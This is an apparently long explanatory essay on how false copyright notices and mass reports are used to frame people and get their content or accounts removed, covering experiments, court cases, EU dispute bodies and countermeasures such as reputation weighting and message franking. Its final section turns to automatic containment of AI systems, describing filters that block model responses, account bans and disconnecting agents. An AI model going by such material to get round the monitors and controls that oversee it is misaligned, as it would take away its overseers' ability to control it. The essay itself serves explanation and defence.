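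Ahlert's American provider asked the complainant to declare a good-faith belief and to accept the penalty of perjury, as the DMCA requires. The researchers weren't willing to commit perjury, so they stopped there. Nas points out that the page might have been removed if they had continued, since the provider gave no sign of having looked at it. The same requirement didn't deter Nicholas Minor, who posed as Bungie.

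Dara's recipients had 36 hours to act under the Indian rules of the time. He concluded that companies tended to save their legal staff for commercially important material and complied mechanically when they had little time and few facts. *Shreya Singhal* has since changed the law he tested, so a private notice like his no longer has the same force in India.

The Israeli results show that companies don't remove everything people report, since most of the image sites left up even the material that did infringe copyright. The IPKat (2017), a blog on intellectual property, reports that Perel found no consistent standard. She also warned that such experiments can breach a platform's terms and perhaps laws against computer intrusion, and called for legal protection for researchers who run them.

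All four tests predate platforms' current AI moderation. The *Press Gazette* removals suggest that defective notices can still succeed, but they don't show how often, because failed attempts rarely make the news.

### Making wrongful removal expensive

If recipients remove too much because wrongful removals cost them nothing, charging them for those removals should help. Fiala and Husovec tested this in a laboratory with 148 students. One player in each pair acted as the provider and had 15 seconds to judge whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" stood for removing content and "no" for keeping it. Half the mazes had a solution.

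Each time a provider wrongly kept something, its risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. A wrongful removal carried no direct penalty for the provider. The other player, the creator, lost 4 of 10 tokens to any removal and could spend 2 on a counter-notice, which had a 25% chance of taking effect. If it took effect, the provider either reversed the decision or lost 1 token.

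A wrong decision to keep content therefore cost a provider up to about 5 tokens on average, while a wrongful removal cost about 0.03. A provider who had no idea whether the maze had a solution should always have answered "yes". The students only partly worked this out. In the last 15 rounds they removed content 65% of the time, and nearly half of those removals were wrong. Their overall error rate rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, and wrongful removals made up a growing share of the errors. Creators learned too, and the share of removals they challenged fell from 20% to 12%.

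In another version of the game, a creator whose counter-notice had failed could pay 5 tokens to take the dispute to an outside body. A creator who won got the content back and received 8 tokens, and the provider bore the cost. Creators now challenged 44% of removals. Wrongful removals fell from 30% of all decisions to 19%, but wrongful decisions to keep content rose from 12% to 18%, though that rise may have been due to chance. Providers' first decisions became less biased towards removal, but the total number of errors in them didn't fall significantly.

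On easy mazes, providers' first decisions improved from 61% correct to 74%. On difficult mazes, they were correct about 55% of the time in both versions. Stronger incentives may therefore help a host reject Rolf's false statements but not help it recognise a page he has planted.

Most of the improvement came from the outside body, which raised the share of cases that ended correctly from 58% to 75%. But the researchers had programmed it never to make a mistake. Real arbitrators will make mistakes and take longer than a computer.

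The scheme left the players' combined earnings about the same but shifted some from providers to creators. Providers' average earnings per round fell from 9.44 tokens to 8.22, and creators' rose from 7.24 to 8.19. A company that removes too much is unlikely to adopt such a scheme voluntarily. The EU wrote a similar one into law in the Digital Services Act.

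## How victims are restored and false reporters punished

Under the Digital Services Act, someone in the EU who loses an account can appeal to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body, without going to court. This applies, for example, to an Instagram user who is banned because of a burst of false reports.

### From appeal to court

Her appeal to Meta, which owns Instagram, is free, but it may never reach a person who can work out what happened. The victims of mass reporting whom Kayser-Bril interviewed in 2021 thought such appeals were useless. Emma, the Dutch teenager, once switched to a business account just so she could contact a Facebook employee. A publisher of feminist books in Norway told him that only personal contacts inside the company had ever got her posts or accounts back. Both experiences predate the Act, which was meant to improve matters.

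Meta may ask Ida to prove who she is, which is easy enough for a shopkeeper but risky for an activist who writes under a false name. Identity checks also don't always keep attackers out. The Iraqi 16-year-old who took over suspended accounts did it by passing Facebook's check, which asked for a photograph of the person claiming the account.

If Rolf had used a copyright notice, Ida could send a counter-notice, but he would then have her name, address and telephone number.

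Appeals Centre Europe is one of nine bodies in the EU that settle disputes between users and platforms, and it describes its process in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In a dispute with Meta, a user fills in a form, and the centre asks Meta for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Staff then decide whether it did. The user pays nothing because the platforms cover the cost. Decisions took 65 days on average between April 2025 and March 2026.

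The platform must engage with the process in good faith but doesn't have to obey the decision. A Romanian user took a TikTok ban for hate speech to the centre in March 2025 and won, and TikTok carried out the decision. Ida's chances against Meta are worse. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that complainants at User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, got the outcome they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which wants platforms to follow its decisions, but that can't explain such a large gap between the two platforms.

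Many people who have been framed can't take their case to an outside dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about copyright, impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. This excludes victims of backdated copyright notices, people falsely reported as impostors, and people whose hacked accounts were used to post forbidden images. Hungary's settlement body also turned away people whose accounts were suspended after a hacking, because it found no distinct decision to challenge. Hacking victims therefore have less chance of an outside hearing than people whose posts were misread by a moderator.

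| Route | Time | Cost to the victim | Who learns the victim's identity | What success brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the platform | Varies widely | None | The platform | Restoration |
| Counter-notice (copyright only) | 10 to 14 business days | None, but a lawyer may be advisable | The platform and the complainant | Restoration, unless the complainant sues |
| Outside settlement in the EU | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe | None, or a small fee in Hungary | The settlement body and the platform | A recommendation |
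| US lawsuit over a false copyright notice | Often years | Legal fees, unless someone takes the case for free | Usually the public | Damages |

### When a short removal is enough

Channel 781 is a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, who post clips of city government meetings on YouTube. In September 2023, the local public access station that had recorded the meetings, Waltham Community Access Corporation, sent YouTube three copyright notices against 15 of the clips. YouTube removed them and disabled the whole channel. Universal Hub, a Boston news site, reported that this happened just before the city's preliminary elections. The videos were restored two months later, too late to inform voters in that election, after what EFF called a lengthy intervention by EFF itself.

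WCAC made the recordings, and a court later accepted that it sincerely believed the clips were infringing, so this case isn't framing as the term is used here. But someone who wanted to silence a critic before an election could get the same result by timing a false report the same way.

News loses its audience in much the same way. Suppose a video gets half its viewers on the first day, a quarter on the second and an eighth on the third. If a false notice takes it down for those three days, it loses seven-eighths of its audience, assuming that people don't come back to look for it. By then the attacker has kept the video from most of its viewers, so it makes little difference whether the platform restores it on day four or two months later.

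Platforms act on complaints far faster than outside bodies correct their mistakes. In the first half of 2025, Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on content after a notice of illegal material, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives a median of less than a day for YouTube, which handled 30% of such notices with no human involvement. The 65-day average at Appeals Centre Europe is about 170 times Facebook's 9.2 hours, though this compares a mean with a median. An outside review should take longer than a first decision, but this gap is too large.

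### What reversal rates can't show

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed the result of an appeal, or 39%, compared with the 30% that the European Commission gave for the Digital Services Act's first two years. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at SHEIN, a shopping site. Google Search disclosed no results for its 17.8 million complaints.

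The difference between YouTube's and TikTok's reversal rates could come entirely from who appeals, even if both platforms make mistakes equally often. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, and each is wrong about 20,000 of them, or 2%. On both platforms, a fifth of the wrongly removed users appeal, and all 4,000 of them win. On one platform, 0.6% of the users who broke the rules also appeal, so it reverses about 40% of the decisions it reviews. On the other, 5% of the rule-breakers appeal, so it reverses only 7.5%.

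A high rate can also reflect leniency or missing paperwork, as when a shop removes a product and restores it once the seller supplies a certificate.

Few people go further than the platform's own appeal. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies in those six months, about one for every 3,000 appeals that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. That rate is weaker evidence of bad moderation than it appears, because of how the cases were decided.

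Of the 10,285 decisions that Appeals Centre Europe issued over its 12 months, 88% favoured the user. But in 7,378 of them the platform hadn't supplied the disputed material, and the centre found for the user by default. Where it did see the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, and most of those cases concerned posts that a platform had refused to remove:

| What the user objected to | Decisions after seeing the material | Share won by the user |
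|---|---|---|
| The platform left harmful material up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's material | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 35% figure is the relevant one for someone in Ida's position, but it is also the least reliable. It covers only people persistent enough to use an outside body, and only cases in which the platform sent that body material to review. If platforms mostly sent the posts they were confident about, the true share of unjustified bans among these disputes would be higher.

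### Meta's disputed bans of 2025

During 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, in some cases for alleged child sexual exploitation. Meta acknowledged a technical error that affected some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. Nobody has shown that attackers caused these bans, but the episode illustrates what happens to appeals when a great many people need one at once.

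Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these quickly became its most common type. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, not all of them from the disputed wave. About 5,000 were within its scope, and most of those concerned Meta. Over the 12 months, it asked Meta for the relevant posts in more than 4,600 cases and received them in fewer than 100, or about 2%.

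Platforms sometimes told the centre that they couldn't find the post, even though the user had supplied all the agreed details, or sent the user's profile bio instead. Some of this may be incompetence rather than obstruction. Eder and colleagues note that some platforms have trouble tracing a moderation decision through their own systems. YouTube originally said that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards required for sharing users' data, according to Black Belt News Network, but has since signed an agreement and started sending material. Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* explains that the centre started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, so Meta has little reason to regard it as a hostile outsider.

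Whatever the reason, the user gets a default decision, which is formally in their favour but usually doesn't change their situation. The centre says that frustrated users write to it every week. People banned for alleged child sexual exploitation didn't get even a default decision, because the centre doesn't take those cases.

Some users turned to regulators. Germany's regulator received 3,321 submissions in 2025, up from 884 in a shorter reporting period in 2024, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. Poorly explained account suspensions were among the main grievances. The regulator passed 237 cases to Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for letting users challenge its decisions breaks the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok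 and Meta may have breached DSA*. The finding isn't final, and Meta can contest it.

### Suing over a false copyright notice

Bungie won its case against Nicholas Minor under section 512(f) of the DMCA, which applies to anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing. The section also covers lies in a counter-notice. Most of the litigation over section 512(f) has been about the word "knowingly".

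In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), the association accused a website of piracy because the site advertised downloads of full-length films, but nobody at the association had tried to download one. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the sender of a notice needs only a sincere belief that infringement occurred, even if that belief is unreasonable.

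*Lenz v. Universal Music* began in 2007, when Universal had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But it kept its test from *Rossi*, so an owner who considers fair use and sincerely reaches the wrong answer isn't liable. The case settled in 2018.

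In *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, Goldman recalls predicting that the sender of a takedown notice would testify to having considered fair use and decided it probably didn't apply, and that this would end the lawsuit. Channel 781's case against WCAC ended in roughly this way on 18 August 2026.

Chris Wangler, the WCAC employee who sent the notices, had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. He decided that some of Channel 781's videos might qualify but that clips copied without editing or commentary did not, and he reported only those clips. The federal court in Massachusetts held that no reasonable jury could find he had failed to consider fair use or didn't believe his own conclusion. It said Section 512(f) doesn't require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". Channel 781 argued that WCAC wanted to censor it, but the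 court considered this irrelevant even if true, because WCAC had done what *Lenz* requires.

EFF, which represented Channel 781, argues that a belief should have to be both sincere and reasonable, because otherwise considering fair use becomes a formality. Wangler had overlooked that the clips were short and that the recordings were factual records of public meetings. EFF also thinks WCAC should have lost under the sincerity test, because there was evidence that it believed people generally needed its permission to reuse the footage. The judge didn't find that the clips infringed anything, and wrote that the court might have come to the opposite conclusion about fair use.

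The court's reading of the text is more convincing, since it is odd to call an honest mistake a knowing misrepresentation. A reasonableness test would also expose people to lawsuits over fair use, on which even judges disagree. EFF still makes a strong point about consequences, because a careless notice can take down the target's whole channel at almost no risk to the sender. In September EFF announced that it would appeal to the First Circuit, which isn't bound by *Rossi* or *Lenz* and can choose a stricter test.

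The choice of test matters less in cases of deliberate framing. If Rolf copies Ida's pattern, backdates the copy and reports the original, he knows he is lying and is liable under either test. The sincerity test mainly helps liars who can pass off a false report as a mistake, such as a politician who owns a recording and claims to have thought a critic's clip was too long.

### Winning, and collecting

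Even victims with a good claim find it hard to recover money. Goldman, who has written about section 512(f) cases for almost two decades, titled one post *In 512(f), the "F" Stands for "Futility"*. Plaintiffs in the cases he lists lost in several ways. One court held that a notice gives no grounds for a claim unless it leads to a removal, so senders aren't liable under 512(f) for failed attempts. Another ordered the plaintiff to pay the defence $91,000.

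Two rulings from September 2026 further limit victims' options. A court in Texas held that section 512(f) allows damages but not an order to stop sending notices, although a few claimants on Goldman's list have obtained such orders. In Oregon, an artist accused a rival of using false notices to get her work removed from Etsy and Shopify. The court let her section 512(f) claim proceed but dismissed her separate claim for business interference because the federal statute displaces it.

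Some false claimants have paid settlements. In August 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady, of Omaha, Nebraska, accusing him of sending false copyright notices against people who made *Minecraft* videos and then demanding money to withdraw the notices. One demand was for $150 by PayPal or $75 in bitcoin. Brady settled that October for $25,000 and publicly apologised for sending dozens of false notices.

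If Brady had expected to make $150 from each victim, even a chance of about 1 in 170 per victim of having to pay $25,000 would have been enough to wipe out his profit. YouTube could make the risk at least that high because it held the records of the notices, had plenty of lawyers and was suing a man who lived in the United States. The creators he targeted also had the advantage of a defendant in the United States, but they lacked YouTube's records and legal staff.

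### Suspending people who file false reports

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn anyone who often submits manifestly unfounded notices, then stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable time. The same rule applies to people who often file manifestly unfounded complaints (in practice, appeals). Before suspending anyone, a platform must consider how many unfounded notices or complaints the person sent, what share of the total they made up, how serious the consequences were and, if it can tell, what the person intended.

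Platforms have used this power almost entirely against people who appeal. According to Maynard, the largest platforms imposed 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints and 438 for unfounded notices in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 92% of the suspensions for complaints. Many of those suspended were probably spammers who appealed every removal. But a creator who is repeatedly framed and keeps losing appeals because nobody reviews them closely would look much the same.

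The 438 is very low. According to Meta, Facebook alone received about 654,000 notices from users in the first half of 2025 and removed or restricted something in response to only 19% of them, which left more than half a million unsuccessful notices. Most were presumably honest, but if just 1% of them came from persistent false reporters who sent ten each, Facebook alone would have had about 530 such people.

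Part of the explanation is that Article 23 covers notices of illegal content, but mass reporters mostly flag posts for breaking a platform's own rules, such as those on spam or impersonation. The European Commission says 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. Platforms may also informally give bad reporters' flags less weight, which wouldn't appear in the count. Kayser-Bril doubted from the start that the rule would change much, because platforms treat a report as valid if the sender declares it was made in good faith.

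A suspension also applies to whoever the platform believes sent the notices. The county office in China avoided a similar penalty by borrowing accounts from friends, relatives and civil servants.

### Attackers who can't be found

A penalty deters an attacker only in proportion to the chance of having to pay it. If an attacker sees a one-in-a-million chance of a judgment like the $8.1 million one against Nicholas Minor, it adds about $8 to the expected cost of an attack.

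Someone framed by a stranger has to find out who did it before suing. A court can order the platform to hand over its records, as the Delhi High Court did, but these may lead only to a hacked account or an invented name. The victim has to pay for all this before there is anyone to sue. Google managed to name the two men in Vietnam, but Ida couldn't have got that far.

The false claimants who paid or went to prison, including Brady, Minor and the two men behind MediaMuv, were all within reach of American courts.

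A lawsuit has better prospects when somebody ordered the attack. The sender of the notices may be an anonymous freelancer overseas, but the customer is often a local competitor with a business to lose. The Dog Book has sued the rival publisher it suspects of ordering the attack on it. If that claim succeeds, it will show that hiring someone to get a competitor banned can cost much more than the advertised fee.

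## Designs that make false reports less effective

Lawsuits and bans don't deter people who can stay anonymous, as Rolf probably can. Ida's host can still protect her by accepting reports more selectively and responding less drastically. Both precautions have drawbacks, mostly for honest reporters and the victims of real attacks.

### Who may report

If the host accepted reports only from people who had proved their identity, Rolf would have to use his own name or somebody else's. Honest reporters may have more to fear from identifying themselves than he does. Wang and colleagues cite one survey in which 46% of Americans who had been harassed online knew the harasser, and another in which 47% of harassed people hadn't reported it. A recipient can reduce the danger by checking reporters' identities without revealing them to the target. Identity checks fail when the attacker borrows a real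 person's identity, as the Chinese county office did by using relatives' accounts.

A recipient can also favour vetted reporters. Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators accredit organisations as trusted flaggers, and platforms must give priority to their notices of illegal content. Applicants have to show expertise, independence from platforms and a record of accurate work. A regulator can suspend or revoke the status of an organisation that sends inaccurate or poorly supported notices. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) reports interviews with people from seven trusted flaggers, one of which had spent six or seven months and more than 200 hours on its application. Someone who wants to take down one small shop is unlikely to do that much work. YouTube applies the same principle when it restricts access to Content ID.

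Trusted flaggers get no extra money for this work, and platforms' forms slow them down. Meta accepts 20 web addresses at a time, and another platform accepts ten, through a link that expires after an hour. The number of trusted flaggers grew from 46 when the researchers began recruiting in October 2025 to 56 by the time they wrote, which is still far too few to replace ordinary users' reports.

Some trusted flaggers start from public complaints, so Rolf could deceive one of them and have his accusation reach the platform with priority. One flagger makes this harder by having two people evaluate every item. Legal scholars cited in the study also worry that if public authorities become trusted flaggers, a government could use platforms to censor its critics.

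A refundable deposit would let anyone who pays it file a report. Suppose Ida's host asks for $50 and keeps it if the target wins an appeal. Losing the deposit would raise Rolf's cost from $20 to $70, so the loss-to-cost ratio in the original case would fall from 100 to 29. But if the host wrongly rejects one true report in ten and keeps those deposits, an honest reporter loses $5 on average to help strangers, and many people would close the page instead of reporting it. Rolf would also get his deposit back if he had planted a page that convinced the host.

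### Weighting reports by past accuracy

A recipient can accept everybody's reports but give more weight to people who have been right before. Let *a* be the share of cases that a reporter judges correctly, whether the target is guilty or innocent. If reporters judge independently, each report should multiply the odds of guilt by

a ÷ (1 − a).

Someone who is right 55% of the time multiplies the odds by about 1.22, and ten such people together multiply them by 7.4. One person who is right 95% of the time multiplies them by 19, and so counts for more than all ten. The table starts from a 1% chance that the target is guilty:

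| Reports received | Odds multiplied by | Resulting chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from people who are right 55% of the time | 7.4 | 7% |
| One from a person who is right 95% of the time | 19 | 16% |
| Ten from fresh accounts, assumed to be right 60% of the time | 58 | 37% |
| Two from borrowed accounts with a 95% record | 361 | 78% |

The recipient has to guess how accurate a new account's reports are. If it assumes 50%, a report doesn't change the odds, even if it comes from a customer whose card number has just been stolen. If it assumes 60%, Rolf can outweigh the reliable reporter with ten accounts he opened this morning. Reports from borrowed accounts with good records carry even more weight.

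The calculation also goes wrong when reporters don't judge independently. Ten accounts that follow Rolf's instructions express one opinion, so the host should multiply the odds only once. With fresh accounts, the chance of guilt would be only 1.5%. A burst of reports within a few minutes suggests somebody organised them, although a real outbreak of card theft can also cause one.

A patient attacker can earn a good record by reporting obvious spam for a few weeks. Planting evidence works even better, because the attacker's accuracy score goes up if the host confirms a report about a page the attacker planted.

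The recipient also needs a reliable way to tell who was right. In X's Community Notes system, users rate one another's proposed corrections to posts. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that the system infers a consensus from the ratings and then judges the raters by it. Users who agreed with the consensus gain influence, while users who disagreed lose influence or the right to take part. A lone dissenter who is right therefore gets the same treatment as one who is wrong. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) raises further doubts about the system's reliability.

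Yahoo Answers had a better standard, since human inspectors checked the flags. Even so, Kayes and colleagues report that it didn't penalise users for false ones, perhaps to avoid discouraging people from reporting. *Cleaning Up the Streets* warns that accuracy scores could alienate committed reporters if the scores don't account for how users see the rules.

Changing the report form is cheaper, but there is little evidence that it helps. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,936 people each flagged posts using one of 54 versions of a form. A text box made people feel more involved, and showing them the platform's rules made the process seem more transparent. Participants also wanted protection against false flags, but the experiment measured how fair the forms seemed, not whether they reduced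 false flags.

### Proof that someone sent a message

Ida's host accepts screenshots, which anyone can doctor, but some messaging platforms can demand much better evidence. End-to-end encryption hides messages from the platform that carries them, so the platform normally can't tell whether a reported message is real, but message franking lets it check. *Outside Looking In* (2022) gives Facebook's encrypted chats as an example but notes that not all encrypted services have message franking.

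Suppose Ida sends Rolf a message. Her app encrypts the text and attaches a commitment, a short code that matches only that text but reveals nothing about it. The platform can't read the message, but it uses a secret key to create a tag recording that the commitment came from Ida. Rolf's app decrypts the text and checks it against the commitment. If he reports the message, his app sends the platform the text, the tag and a key that opens the commitment, and the platform checks that they all match. The check fails if Rolf changes even one word, and he can't make a tag for a message Ida never sent.

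Moderators need to see the reported messages to check a report, so honest reporters lose some privacy. According to Wang and colleagues, WhatsApp sends moderators the last five messages of a conversation when a user reports an account, and Facebook Messenger sends the last 30. Signal and Matrix don't show moderators the reported message, which protects reporters' privacy but means that nobody can check what they allege.

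A report can mislead even when every message in it is genuine. Suppose Rolf tells Ida that his new wool has arrived, then asks what to do with an old box full of moths, and she answers "Burn it". If he reports only the first and last messages, she appears to be threatening his stock. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, point out that ordinary franking doesn't reveal such omissions. In their design, the platform counts the messages each person has sent and received in a conversation, and includes the four current counts in its tags. A moderator can then see the order of the reported messages and that one is missing. Ida can supply the missing message, with proof that it is real.

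Franking prevents false claims about which account sent a message, much as source-address filtering blocks packets with forged senders. It doesn't prove who was using the account. It also relies on an honest platform, because anyone with the platform's secret key could make a tag for a message that nobody sent.

### Systems in which nobody can be framed

Cryptographers have defined a stronger protection called non-frameability. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) is about schemes that let members of a changing group sign messages anonymously on the group's behalf. In a knitting guild with 50 members, for example, anyone could verify that some member signed a letter, but only one official could find out who, and the official would have to provide a proof that others can check. The scheme is non-frameable if all the guild's officials and 49 of its members, working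 together, can't produce a valid proof that the remaining member signed something she didn't.

More exactly, any attacker with realistic computing power must have only a negligible chance of success, meaning a chance that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length. This is possible because Ida creates her own secret key and shares it with nobody. An official who handed out the keys could sign as her. In mass reporting, Rolf gains from every extra accuser he recruits, but here extra accusers don't help him if they lack Ida's key.

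*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system with a similar guarantee for networks of computers that belong to different owners. Each computer keeps a signed log of the messages it sends and receives. Other computers can request the log and replay it through a reference copy of the software. If the reference copy's behavior doesn't match the log, they have proof of a fault that anyone can verify, and they mark the computer "exposed". If a computer doesn't answer, they mark it "suspected" and can stop dealing with it until it replies, which clears the suspicion.

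A computer that has followed the rules never gets exposed, however many others accuse it, but it can still come under suspicion. An attacker who cut its connection could have it isolated, but only for as long as the interruption lasted.

PeerReview also can't check a computer's reports about the outside world. A faulty weather station can report a breeze as a gale and still have a consistent log. In addition, PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected a correctly working computer. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore consider PeerReview insufficient by itself where the damage is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money it shouldn't.

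PeerReview requires honest participants to use extra computing power and network traffic. If the system has to catch every fault, the traffic grows with the square of the number of computers, so going from 100 computers to 1,000 multiplies it by 100. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault greatly reduces the traffic. The software must also be deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same messages in the same way. Ida's host couldn't use PeerReview to judge Rolf's complaint, because replaying a log can't show whether a checkout page is defrauding customers.

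### Ethereum's automatic penalties

Ethereum, the network behind the cryptocurrency ether (ETH), punishes offenders automatically and accepts only evidence that is very hard to forge. Computers called validators, each backed by a deposit of at least 32 ETH, sign votes on which blocks of transactions to accept. If a validator signs contradictory messages, such as two different blocks for the same position in the chain, anyone who sees both can use them as evidence. The network then "slashes" the validator, taking part of its deposit and expelling it. According to *Too Late to Slash* (2026), most current blockchains accept such a pair of signatures as proof.

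*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) formally defines this protection as accountable safety. If the network ever accepts conflicting histories, the evidence must identify at least a certain number of the validators responsible, and the probability that it identifies an honest validator must be negligible.

A system can require proof and still act quickly. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, and in 81% of them the network caught the violation within ten slots, or two minutes. AMBCrypto reports that fewer than 500 of 1.2 million validators have been slashed since 2020.

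Most of these validators apparently belonged to operators who made a mistake. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, attributes all but one known slashing to people who ran the same signing keys on two machines, perhaps because they wanted a backup. The network slashed 39 validators in September 2025. cryptonewz (2025) reports that routine maintenance at the staking company Ankr triggered some of these penalties, and that investigators blamed others on a duplicate setup after a move between providers.

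An isolated mistake now costs a validator little. The initial penalty used to be 1/32 of the validator's balance, but Ethereum's *beacon chain* specification now sets it at 1/4,096. For a validator with 32 ETH, the penalty fell from 1 ETH to 0.0078 ETH, or about $21 at the price in early October 2026. For about 36 days, the validator also pays small penalties and earns nothing from voting. AMBCrypto reported losses of about 0.3 ETH per validator in September 2025, which is hard to reconcile with these rules unless some validators had much larger balances.

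A further penalty depends on how many other validators the network slashes at around the same time:

penalty = B × 3S ÷ T, up to a maximum of B.

A slashed validator's penalty depends on the combined balance of all validators slashed within 18 days before or after it. If that combined balance is 1% of the total balance of all active validators, each slashed validator loses 3% of its own balance. If it is a third of the total, each loses its whole balance. One operator's mistake therefore costs little, while a coordinated attack on the network can cost those who take part everything they staked.

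But someone who steals a validator's signing key can sign two contradictory messages. As with planted material, checking the evidence would confirm it, because the network can verify that the owner's key signed both messages but not that the owner did. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) analyses how an extortionist could threaten to sign such messages unless the owner paid. This is a theoretical model, not a recorded case. A thief with one key could now do little damage, but a thief with the keys to a tenth of all deposits could destroy about 30% of each victim's balance.

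### Acting before anyone has checked

Many reports can't come with this kind of proof, and recipients still have to respond to them. A recipient can limit the damage from false ones by acting more narrowly or more slowly, but a real attacker benefits from the delay. Suppose that a page on Ida's site really is stealing 20 card numbers an hour. The delays in this table are invented:

| The host's response | Time until the theft stops | Card numbers lost |
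|---|---|---|
| Suspend the whole site at once | None | 0 |
| Disable only the reported page, so that the thief moves to another | 1 hour | 20 |
| Warn Ida, then suspend the site if nothing changes | 4 hours | 80 |
| Wait for a second source to confirm the report | 2 hours | 40 |
| Have an employee on call confirm it | 15 minutes | 5 |
| Have an employee confirm it the next day | 24 hours | 480 |
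| Wait an hour because the site is 100 times as busy as Ida's | 1 hour | 2,000 |

Disabling only the reported page would have prevented itch.io's outage, and it stops most thieves who haven't prepared a second page. A warning helps the owner of a hacked site, who can remove the page herself, but it also gives a guilty owner a chance to move elsewhere.

A second source is useful if it is independent. If one false report in ten convinces the host, and a separate scanner wrongly confirms one in 20 of those, only one in 200 gets through. But two security companies that use the same blocklist amount to one source, and a page Rolf planted will convince them both.

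The hardest choice is whether to delay action against high-impact targets, because a wrongful suspension and an ignored theft both do the most harm on the busiest sites. The host should immediately assign more people to such a case rather than let it wait longer.

How long to wait for a human check depends on how fast the damage grows. Suppose the page steals 20 card numbers an hour and each costs somebody $50, for $1,000 of damage an hour, while a wrongful suspension costs Ida $2,000. If the report has a 60% chance of being true, each hour of waiting has an expected cost of $600, and a conclusive check saves an expected $800 by preventing a wrongful suspension. The check is therefore worth waiting for if it takes less than 80 minutes. Yahoo Answers' inspectors dealt with most reports within a day and all of them within three, which is acceptable for rude answers but far too slow for card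 theft.

A recipient can avoid the delay by acting at once and reversing the action if it was wrong, but some actions take a long time to reverse. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet company that also runs Ethereum validators for customers, found an intruder in its systems on 28 September 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *MetaMask признала кражу эфира* that the intruder had redirected some of the validators' fees and taken about 0.385 ETH, roughly $1,000. MetaMask says it corrected the payment addresses the same day. It also began withdrawing the affected validators from the network as a precaution. According to an outside analysis, there were 16,965 of them, with deposits of 565,056 ETH.

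The withdrawals lengthened the queue to leave the network from three and a half days to almost two weeks, according to Harrison (2026), in *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*. Lido, a service that used MetaMask's validators, expected them to take up to 45 days to leave and return. If validators earn 3% a year and these missed 30 days of earnings, their owners lost about 1,400 ETH, or 3,600 times what the thief took.

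MetaMask had reason to fear a larger loss. If the intruder had also stolen the signing keys, slashing all the affected validators would have destroyed about 25,000 ETH, assuming total Ethereum deposits of 38 million ETH. But the network can slash a validator while it waits in the queue, so withdrawing gave little protection against someone who already had the keys. MetaMask was responding to a real break-in, not a false report, but someone who wanted to hurt the company or its customers might be able to provoke the same response with an equally small theft.

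Ida's host can reverse its decisions much faster. It could disable her checkout immediately, for 15 minutes, while an employee looks at the page. A real thief would get no more card numbers during that time, and if the report was false, Ida would lose about $6 of sales. The checkout should come back automatically if nobody confirms the report in time, so that a forgotten ticket can't keep it closed for days. However, this means a real thief can resume stealing if the employee is late.

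Rolf could also keep the checkout closed by sending the same report every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. To prevent this, the host should ask for new evidence before acting on a repeated accusation. But a real thief could exploit that rule by reporting his own page while it was still harmless, waiting for the host to clear it, and then adding the card-stealing code.

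## How AI systems are contained automatically and what triggers it

Companies that run AI systems face much the same choices as Ida's host, but about conversations, accounts and AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as using websites or running code, to complete a task. Suppose Ida has an agent that answers her customers and orders wool. The developer of the model behind it can block a single answer or close her account. Her host can disconnect the machine the agent runs on, a website can block it, and a government can order the model withdrawn from every customer at once. All of these measures exist in some form, but most systems designed specifically for a rogue AI are still only planned.

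### Filters and account bans

The quickest measure is a filter, or classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and stops the main model from responding if something looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company, which develops the Claude models, deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. No person approves a block. The user gets a notice, and an older model handles the request instead.

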